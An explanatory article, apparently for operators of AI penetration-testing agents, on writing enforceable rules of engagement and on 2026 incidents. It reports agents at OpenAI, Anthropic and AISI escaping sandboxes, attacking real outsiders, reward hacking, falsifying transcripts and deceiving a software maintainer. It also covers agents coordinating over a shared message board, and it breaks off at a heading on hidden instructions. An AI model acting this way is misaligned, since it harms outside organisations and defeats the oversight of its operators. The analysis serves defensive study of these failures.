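Suppose a firm wants an agent to test its live payroll application. The firm runs the application on its own two web servers, but employees sign in through a login service rented from a supplier that has not agreed to a test. The firm's first draft of the rules has six clauses that a human team could probably work with. The table restates each clause in a form that software can check.

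| Draft clause | Rule that software can check |
|---|---|
| Test the payroll application. | The agent can connect only to the two web servers, listed by address. |
| Leave the login service alone. | The agent cannot reach the supplier's addresses or the application's login page. A separate program signs in to two test accounts and passes the open sessions to the agent. |
| Work outside office hours. | Testing runs from 20:00 to 05:00 on ten listed dates, none within two days of payday. At 05:00 the harness ends every running command. |
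| Don't guess passwords aggressively. | The agent may try one password per account per hour, and only on the web servers' own administrator accounts. The limit covers all copies of the agent together. |
| Treat personal data with care. | Both test accounts belong to invented employees. The harness pauses the run if a page shows a real employee's number. |
| Stop if anything goes wrong. | A separate program opens a test payslip every 20 seconds. Two failures in a row end the run, and only the head of security can restart it. |

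The second rule has to cover the login page because the application passes whatever anyone types there to the supplier's servers. Blocking the supplier's addresses would not stop an attack on the page from reaching those servers, because the agent would never connect to them directly.

The password limit is modeled on Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, in which the testing firm limits itself to one attempt per hour on each domain account, the kind employees use across a company network. With an agent, the firm also has to specify how attempts are counted across sub-agents. If eight sub-agents each keep to the limit separately, an account could receive eight attempts in an hour and lock.

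The agent can look for a serious weakness without touching anyone's data by using accounts for two invented employees. It signs in as the first and tries to open the second's payslip. If that works, the agent has proved that employees can read each other's payslips, and it has no reason to open a real employee's.

Something outside the model has to enforce these rules, because a model can ignore its instructions. The firm also has to accept that some findings will remain unproven. For example, the agent might find a configuration file containing the key that the application uses to communicate with the supplier's login service. Trying the key would prove that it works, but would also mean entering the supplier's system without consent. The agent should report the key without trying it. The firm can then replace the key or ask the supplier for written permission to test it.

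Two common clauses are missing from the table because software can check them only in part. The first is that the test must cause no disruption. The payslip check will detect a crashed server, but it won't detect that the agent has filled a manager's approval queue with fake expense claims, or changed a tax setting that nobody will look at until payday. The firm can add more checks, such as a trial pay run each morning to compare with the previous day's, but only for the kinds of harm it has thought of.

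The other is that testers should use proportionate force. Suppose the agent finds a flaw that would give it control of a web server, but exploiting it crashes the server one time in twenty. An experienced tester would consider how long it would take to repair the server and how close payday is. The tester might also ask whether the administrators would fix the flaw without a demonstration. If they would, there is no reason to take the risk.

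The firm can approximate this judgement by requiring a person to approve any attack that might crash a server. XBOW recommends mandatory review for other steps as well, including moving from one machine to another and opening sensitive data. Somebody still has to decide which attacks need approval, and there may be nobody available to approve them at night. The rules should therefore state what the agent does if nobody responds. For a payroll system, the safest choice is to skip the attack and report the flaw as unconfirmed.

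## How did OpenAI's test agents come to attack OpenAI's own systems?

OpenAI's agents attacked its research systems while looking for a way to pass a test. They got that far because the service that supplied their software could reach systems they could not. The test was ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation in which an agent must build a working attack on software with a particular flaw. The instructions told each agent to use only that flaw and warned that any other method would fail. A sandbox was meant to enforce this limit, but the agents went beyond the limit and got out of the sandbox.

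Most of the public facts come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Two models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. One was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers but was running without its usual filters.

### The package service

The sandboxes were supposed to have no uncontrolled route to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use its own installation of Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores software packages and fetches new ones from outside. Many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential. This arrangement was safe only as long as agents used Artifactory just to install software.

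On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not intended to make the task impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files, failed, and happened to leave a file of its own there. Four days later, another agent was missing a different file. It thought some other agent might have a copy, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using Artifactory as a message board. They didn't need to break into anything, since the shared credential let them write files.

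By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory, and they learned about it partly from the board. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around this time. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or what it meant.

### The June 27 alert and the July 7 restart

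On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory through a flaw in how it renewed login tokens. They created administrator accounts for themselves and, within three days, were running their own commands on the service.

Almost at once, on June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

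The scan was not part of the test, even though its source was known, because each agent had an assigned target and no reason to search the rest of the network. OpenAI does not give the reason for that advice, but a scan may have seemed normal for a test of hacking ability.

The agents kept control of Artifactory for another week, until their traffic crashed it late on July 4. On July 5, investigators found the unauthorized administrator account and the agents' command tools. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flawed functions and built a fresh copy of the service. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

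After the restart, the new Artifactory could still reach the internet, the agents could still reach Artifactory, and ExploitGym still contained tasks that no model had solved. Closing the agents' earlier route was supposed to contain them, but just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt service. Later that day they were passing messages again, this time in the names of folders they could create without logging in.

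These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the first internet route were open. Anything the model had learned from using the board's notes therefore remained after the board was erased.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations, and agents stuck on their tasks inferred that it might hold material about ExploitGym. They first took over a customer's application running at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. The application did not require a login. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the application's harness exposed an entry point that the original benchmark software doesn't have.

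On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On July 11, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal its passwords. Later that day, they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 production workers in all and copied four private code repositories.

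Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported an intrusion by autonomous AI agents but said the company did not know which model they used. Hugging Face's security software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, had flagged the attack. Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. They had to use a freely downloadable model because the filters on commercial models blocked the attack commands in the log. Any operator that investigates its own agent could hit the same problem.

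The two companies' accounts broadly agree but differ in detail. Hugging Face's first disclosure said the attack affected a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reported no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI's later report adds that agents also altered a private code repository and connected one of their outside machines to Hugging Face's internal network. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, and behaved somewhat cautiously. Such caution limits damage, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace its credentials.

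On July 17, before either company knew that the intrusion came from OpenAI, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

### The attack on OpenAI's infrastructure

Agents had been attacking OpenAI's own systems throughout. On July 9, one agent replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's storage with an image it controlled. The aim was to get the agent's assigned target to load the replacement, which would have let the agent pass the test. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded it. On July 13, agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its login tokens and gave themselves administrator access again.

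On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found what they needed to recover that key, because earlier agents had left it in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the system could read. They regained administrator control without repeating the attack. The model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release. Dubach records that OpenAI had said earlier that Astra was not involved. The technical report is consistent with that, since it describes this as a distinct model with different later training.

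OpenAI's log of key events shows how much the agents did that day after the first alert.

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. |
| 15:59 | Agents break out of a container and take control of the machine that runs it. |
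| 16:48 | An agent creates another Artifactory administrator account. |
| 17:34 | An agent solves an assigned hacking task in the intended way. |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |

Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. Agents also gained full administrator rights over a group of research machines and created network connections that may have exposed some of those machines to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

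On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its own investigation. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym that day and disclosed its role on July 21.

### What the agents were after

The independent evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the July message board in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

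OpenAI's technical report describes agents that wanted to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents instead wanted to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret flag for any task, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they got the flag. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts.

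OpenAI had never switched on that second check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag on the first evening. The attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing, even as a way to cheat.

The transcripts also show that agents recognized the limits they were exceeding. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

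Agents also interfered with the record of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, they falsified a command's recorded output as a small test of a technique they intended to use on the scorer. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave the investigators.

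The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI limited their review to June 26 through July 13 and could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were so long that the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, read most of them. Their findings support OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, but the investigators did not examine the July 19 attack on OpenAI, the training that produced the behavior, or the safeguards that failed to stop it.

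### The causes OpenAI names

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Some of the unsolved tasks may simply be very hard. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the benchmark's developers that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the assigned flaw. If that is right, models must have produced some of their correct answers another way, since only 22% of the tasks were unsolved.

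Agents rarely gave up. To measure their full capabilities, OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the board. The effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from the effect of the tasks, since an agent with an unsolvable task also has the most reason to keep going.

Training had rewarded some of this behavior. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time, but its tools could not set the time. The agent took administrator control of the machine, used it to change the time and received the reward. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that such probing had become more common as training went on.

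The message board made matters worse because agents accepted goals from one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorization and ran the code. This exchange worked much like a prompt injection, although the incident as a whole was overreach because no outsider was involved.

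OpenAI also blames its own setup. The shared credential gave every agent a place to write. The filters and review systems that protect customers were off, and the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they would probably do worse against something new.

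### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its scope during ExploitGym. With the harness and instructions that customers get, the rate could be less than a hundredth of the rate under the bare instructions used for research models. This is the most encouraging result in the report for operators, because most of them will use a released model in a finished product.

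OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. It describes the harness in one place as ChatGPT's and in another as that of Codex, its coding agent. The harness and the instructions changed together, so the experiments can't separate their effects. They also don't show whether the better-behaved agents solved as many tasks, which matters because an agent that gives up early would score well on this test but be of little use as a penetration tester.

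Making each agent less likely to attack may also fail to prevent an incident when there are many agents. If each of *n* agents independently has a chance *p* of starting an attack, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* falls a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. The chance of an attack then drops from about 10% to 0.1% for an operator with ten agents, but only from near certainty to 63% for an operator with 10,000. One agent may be enough to cause an incident, since hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face after a single agent found the way in.

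### Containment or alignment?

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment here means that a model pursues what its developers intend and stays within the limits they would want.

There is a good case for blaming the containment. On July 9, an agent that had taken control of its sandbox's virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through Artifactory, an exception to those controls that OpenAI had left open to every agent. Without that exception, Hugging Face would have been safe from these agents regardless of their goals.

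Gaps in the sandbox made the attack possible, but the agents also chose to use them. They spent days looking for gaps, found several that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about, and carried on after writing down that they were out of scope. Other agents with the same sandbox and the same board refused. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had a model that treated its limits as obstacles to get around.

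People's decisions also mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized the signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. But stopping the run on June 27 might not have been enough by itself. When OpenAI did stop its evaluations on July 5, the agents were on the internet again within about a day of the restart. In both cases, OpenAI did not understand what the agents had been doing, although the team that saw the board in May partly did.

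Containment matters more for an organization that buys its model, because it controls the containment but can't retrain the model. It should still assume that a capable agent will test every exception in its network rules. OpenAI has since narrowed the exceptions in its own rules.

### An agent aimed at its operator on purpose

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents at once, let some run for days, and used an unreleased research model trained for persistence. Few other operators will do these things. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to the research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a released model can also take part in such an attack once its filters are off, as they may have to be for a penetration test.

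An agent told to break into a well-defended system may also face an impossible task, with no way to succeed within its scope. The better the organization's security, the more often this will happen. The operator should therefore accept "no way in found" as a complete result and say so in the agent's instructions.

Shared services are a problem here too. In the payroll example, the agent could connect only to two web servers. If the firm added an internal package service to that list so that the agent could install a tool, the agent might also be able to reach whatever the package service can reach. The firm therefore has to check both the services on the list and what those services can reach.

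OpenAI's agents also started in a sandbox with a low-level credential and had to gain most of their access themselves, whereas an operator's agent may start on the internal network with several working accounts. When the test ends, the operator has to remove whatever the agent collected. The agents of July 19 needed only what earlier agents had left behind, so an operator should replace any key that an agent has seen, even if the agent reported it properly.

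OpenAI's responders correctly identified the company's own test as the source of the June 27 alert and let the test continue. This may be the hardest part of the incident to avoid repeating. Security staff at a company that tests its own network will see scans and break-in attempts from their own agent every day, and the explanation "it's only the test" will nearly always be true. They can catch an attack on a system outside the test only if they compare each alert's target with the agent's list of permitted targets, and stop the run when the target isn't on the list.

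## Why did agents in other cyber tests attack real outsiders?

The agents attacked outsiders because they could reach the internet, their tasks were hard or impossible, and their instructions did not rule out such attacks. OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox before they could attack Hugging Face. In tests by Anthropic and by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, the agents already had internet access. This was a mistake in Anthropic's case, but AISI had allowed it on purpose.

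These conditions made the attacks possible. They don't fully explain why some models kept going after seeing signs that their targets were real.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organization's systems. In August 2026 it found a fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

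The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. All seven were attempts at capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the models did have access. The instructions did not say which systems were in scope.

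| Model | Where the task went wrong | What the model did to outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version (1 run) | The model cut off its own target by giving it a conflicting network address. | Took administrator access to an outside machine and read one person's data. | Briefly wondered whether the machine was unrelated, then carried on. |
| Opus 4.7 (4 runs) | The model could not find the flag on the intended target. | Broke into a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and copied user data. | Recognized that the company was real and carried on. |
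| Mythos 5 (1 run) | The model's plan depended on publishing software on a public registry. | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed. | Explained the signs away and carried on. |
| Internal research model (1 run) | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. | Decided the internet was a replica, but stopped on recognizing a real company. |

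Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. According to a document in the simulated network, an employee regularly installed a particular Python package. No package with that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and the model decided to publish a malicious one. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target installs. The model spent most of the run trying to register an account and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

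PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

The early version of Opus 4.6 behaved differently at first. When it realized that it had made its task impossible, it tried the command for ending the run, which failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to reach its target and eventually broke into a stranger's machine.

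### The fictional company with a real name

The four Opus 4.7 runs began with a naming error. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise in which the model helps a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name. They normally check such names against existing companies and websites, but they missed a little-known domain that matched the invented name.

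The model's instructions included the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target, but did not restrict the model to those addresses. In most runs, it stayed within them anyway. In the others, it usually strayed only after hundreds of turns, when it had failed at the intended target and started looking for anything else that belonged to the company.

Irregular says the error affected models from several of its customers. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside system after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access.

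Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise, but Anthropic's first three incidents each came from a different exercise. The naming error explains why Opus 4.7 chose its victim, but the package on PyPI and the research model's search through neighboring machines required only the open connection.

Irregular also argues that the incident shows little about any particular model, because the real site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken in. That is a fair point about skill, but an attack also depends on a model's willingness, which differed widely between models in Anthropic's later experiments.

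### Anthropic's two readings

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models there was no internet access, and such exercises often contain realistic details, so those details were not clear evidence that a target was real. The research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had also stopped on its own. Anthropic thought the models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained the scope.

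By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the models. It now found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily in July on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

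The new evidence came largely from replays. Anthropic's researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed some of the information in it and had the model continue many times, usually with simulated tool results. They compared how often the attack went ahead with and without the change. Unlike reading a transcript, this comparison can show that a piece of information affects behavior. However, the model starts from a transcript in which it has already misbehaved, which may encourage it to continue misbehaving.

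### Clues about permission and clues about reality

Opus 4.7 responded to clues about permission. The researchers replayed its attack with three different additions to the transcript.

| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
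| A banner on the system saying that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference, presumably because Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real. When the researchers interrupted the attack to ask, it said the company was real 89% of the time. But it also said it was authorized 75% of the time, and usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organizers. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. In the replays, however, it raised the question of permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

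Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to settle on the PyPI plan, the researchers added evidence that the systems were real. The model then wrote that they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before. In one replay it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

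A blunter statement in the tool's output, that the host was live on the public internet and not part of the exercise, had more effect. In replays with this statement, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated registry to use instead.

Anthropic also tested whether the evidence that the systems were real had been too unclear for the model to recognize. It showed each tool result from the incident by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% of them as real. This is the strongest evidence against the July reading, because the model could recognize the signs when it was not carrying out an attack.

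The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because in replays from the moment it recognized the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. July's encouraging comparison between the models had relied on a single run in which the research model happened to stop.

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5, in a user message, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when its next action came directly after the message, but only 40% of the time when there were three turns in between.

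The reminder came after Mythos 5 had already begun a harmful course of action, so a rule given at the beginning might work better. But the result supports having the harness repeat the rules of engagement during a test. It also suggests that repetition alone won't restrain an agent over a run as long as this one, which lasted almost 1,900 actions.

### Newer models and Anthropic's training choice

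Anthropic compared models from a fresh start on simulated challenges it had built so that the only solution lay outside the stated scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of its runs. Two newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

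Since these challenges did state a scope, the result counts against Anthropic's July suggestion that clear instructions would probably have been enough, at least for Mythos 5. The percentages are less reliable. Another model ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised them. In every harmful run, the model being tested had also concluded, correctly this time, that something around it was fake.

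Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training, but it now regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, one of which had practiced on deliberately impossible tasks where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic worried that this practice made models lazy, and its employees found the version without it much more usable. Alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic released the version without the practice.

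Later experiments suggest that the practice reduces biased reasoning and probably does not cause much laziness. The episode gives operators a reason to be careful with praise for a model's persistence, because a persistent penetration tester is useful only while it still has permitted things to try.

### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's incident took place from July 25 to 28, 2026. The institute was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs.

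AISI says how many runs used each of the two models involved, and that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run. The other nine runs must therefore have been Mythos 5's, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

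The totals match the passages Willison (2026) quotes from AISI's technical report, though those passages do not break the runs down by model. The runs affected one another, so the 21% is not quite the chance that a fresh run of Mythos 5 will go wrong. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

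In the worst run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found a real software project that it took to be part of the test. It proposed a malicious change to the code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

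No model in Anthropic's four incidents tried to hide what it had done or to work with other agents, which Anthropic cited as a sign that the misbehavior was narrow. But AISI saw both behaviors from Mythos 5 within a few days of testing, so their absence from Anthropic's few runs was weak evidence about what the model would do elsewhere.

Willison was most surprised that AISI had put no limits on the agents' network access. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that kept them away from its own systems, and none tried to break out, but this left everyone else on the internet exposed. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough.

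### Misconfigured tasks and missing prohibitions

In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that every solution required going beyond the intended scope. According to a reader who summarized the technical report in a comment on Bruce Schneier's article about the incident, AISI had sometimes given agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one. The reader also quotes a line in the instructions that told agents to try other methods if the first one failed.

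AISI had not told the agents to keep their attacks off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. It had not thought such instructions were clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

The mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI does not say how many of the ten runs were like this, so it is impossible to tell how much the faulty instructions raised the rate.

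Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published instructions and concluded that the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules. He compared them to a genie that grants a wish too literally. This seems mostly right about the original runs. AISI listed what was out of scope, but no such list could name every software developer on the internet. When researchers later questioned Mythos 5, it occasionally cited the maintainer's absence from the list as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. A list of permitted targets would have left less room for that argument.

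But closing the loophole did not always stop the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run for AISI. On long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the transcript with a summary to stay within the amount of text the model can read. They cut the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

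Given about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even given all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section in which they explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

As the researchers acknowledge, a summary is an odd place for a prohibition. An operator would normally put it in the main instructions, but 12% is still a high failure rate for an explicit prohibition. Asking an agent about the rules is also a risky way to check its understanding, because in the replays Mythos 5 could give the right answer and then attack anyway.

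### A stated scope in 100 scenarios

AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges that each described a particular target as in scope. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and classified the reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
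| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Scope or harm |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Scope or harm |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Scope or harm |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Scope or harm |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Scope or harm |

The low figures may understate how often these models would attack in other conditions. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and they may behave worse when they don't suspect it.

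GPT-6 Astra's 32% is uncertain because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed the targets were real, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

In both Anthropic's simulation and AISI's, Mythos 5 had a much higher rate of harmful behavior than the other models tested. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was 33% in one and 0.3% in the other, but these figures don't measure the same thing, because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and the automated testers differed. An operator can reasonably use such tests to avoid the worst model, but not to predict how often a better one will go out of scope on a particular network.

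### From these tests to an operator's own agent

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain, since one company had built all four of Anthropic's tests. That is a good explanation for the open connection in those cases, but it does not fit AISI, which gave its agents internet access itself. It also leaves out the differences between models. In May 2026, a Google model also broke into three real systems, one of them by guessing passwords, during a test that Irregular ran. By Google's account, which Willison quotes, the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the system belonged to a real company.

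An operator's agent will normally know that it is on a live network, so it won't have the excuse that Mythos 5 relied on. But it also can't treat signs that a target is real as a reason to stop, because its permitted targets are real too. The closest parallel is therefore the Opus 4.7 runs, in which the model knew it was attacking a real company and assumed it had permission because the names matched and the network didn't block it. An agent could easily make the same mistake at a company with subsidiaries, suppliers and old domains. Its list of permitted addresses should therefore come with an instruction to treat anything else as forbidden, even if it carries the company's name.

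None of the public incidents shows how often an agent will go out of scope when its instructions include such a list and its cyber safeguards are on. The available rates come from very different conditions: Anthropic's first review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's rate was one in 12. Anthropic reviewed many kinds of evaluation, and most presumably gave the model no working route to the internet, whereas AISI gave every agent one.

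Anthropic later ran the filters from its released models on the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters would have stopped all three almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack exercise. Instructions for an authorized test would describe one too, so the experiment does not show whether a filter can allow an attack on a permitted server and block the same attack on a server that is off limits.

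Anthropic's replays support one simple precaution. The researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending the task if its environment had failed, and promised not to penalize it for using the command. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone, whereas in the original run it had gone on to attack an outsider. An operator should give its agent such a command and check that it works before the test, since the early version of Opus 4.6 had one and tried eight times to quit.

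## Can the system under test take over the agent?

The system under test can take over the agent, at least in the laboratory, where several research teams have hijacked offensive agents using only a target they controlled. Unlike the overreach at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, a hijacking involves an outsider. The outsider doesn't need to break into the operator's network first, because the agent connects to the outsider's machine as part of its work.

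### Why these agents are easy to mislead

An offensive agent has to run unfamiliar code as well as read hostile text. An office assistant loses little by refusing to open a stranger's program, but a penetration tester who ignored every script, password file and odd tool on a target would miss many real weaknesses.

T Y and Nath sort attackers by what they can influence: the model's training, the text an agent reads during a test, or the machinery that connects agents and tools. They consider control of the text the most realistic threat to a working agent, because the target is an untrusted source of information. This attacker needs no access to the model and may only need to control a web page or an error message that the agent reads.

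An organization's own systems can contain hostile content, because outsiders write much of what those systems store, such as product reviews, support tickets and uploaded CVs.

Filters help less here than they would elsewhere because a permitted command and a forbidden one can be almost identical, a problem that T Y and Nath call policy proximity. In the payroll example, a scan of the firm's web server and a scan of the supplier's login server would differ only in the address.

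The agent's own judgement is no more reliable. In their slides *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, Pasquini and Bazyli argue that "hacking the target" and "hacking you" are harder to tell apart in this work than in other settings. Suppose an agent finds an unfamiliar program on a server. The program might be a leaked administrator's tool that opens the customer database, or it might be a trap. Either way, the operator sent the agent to investigate such things.

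### Hidden instructions

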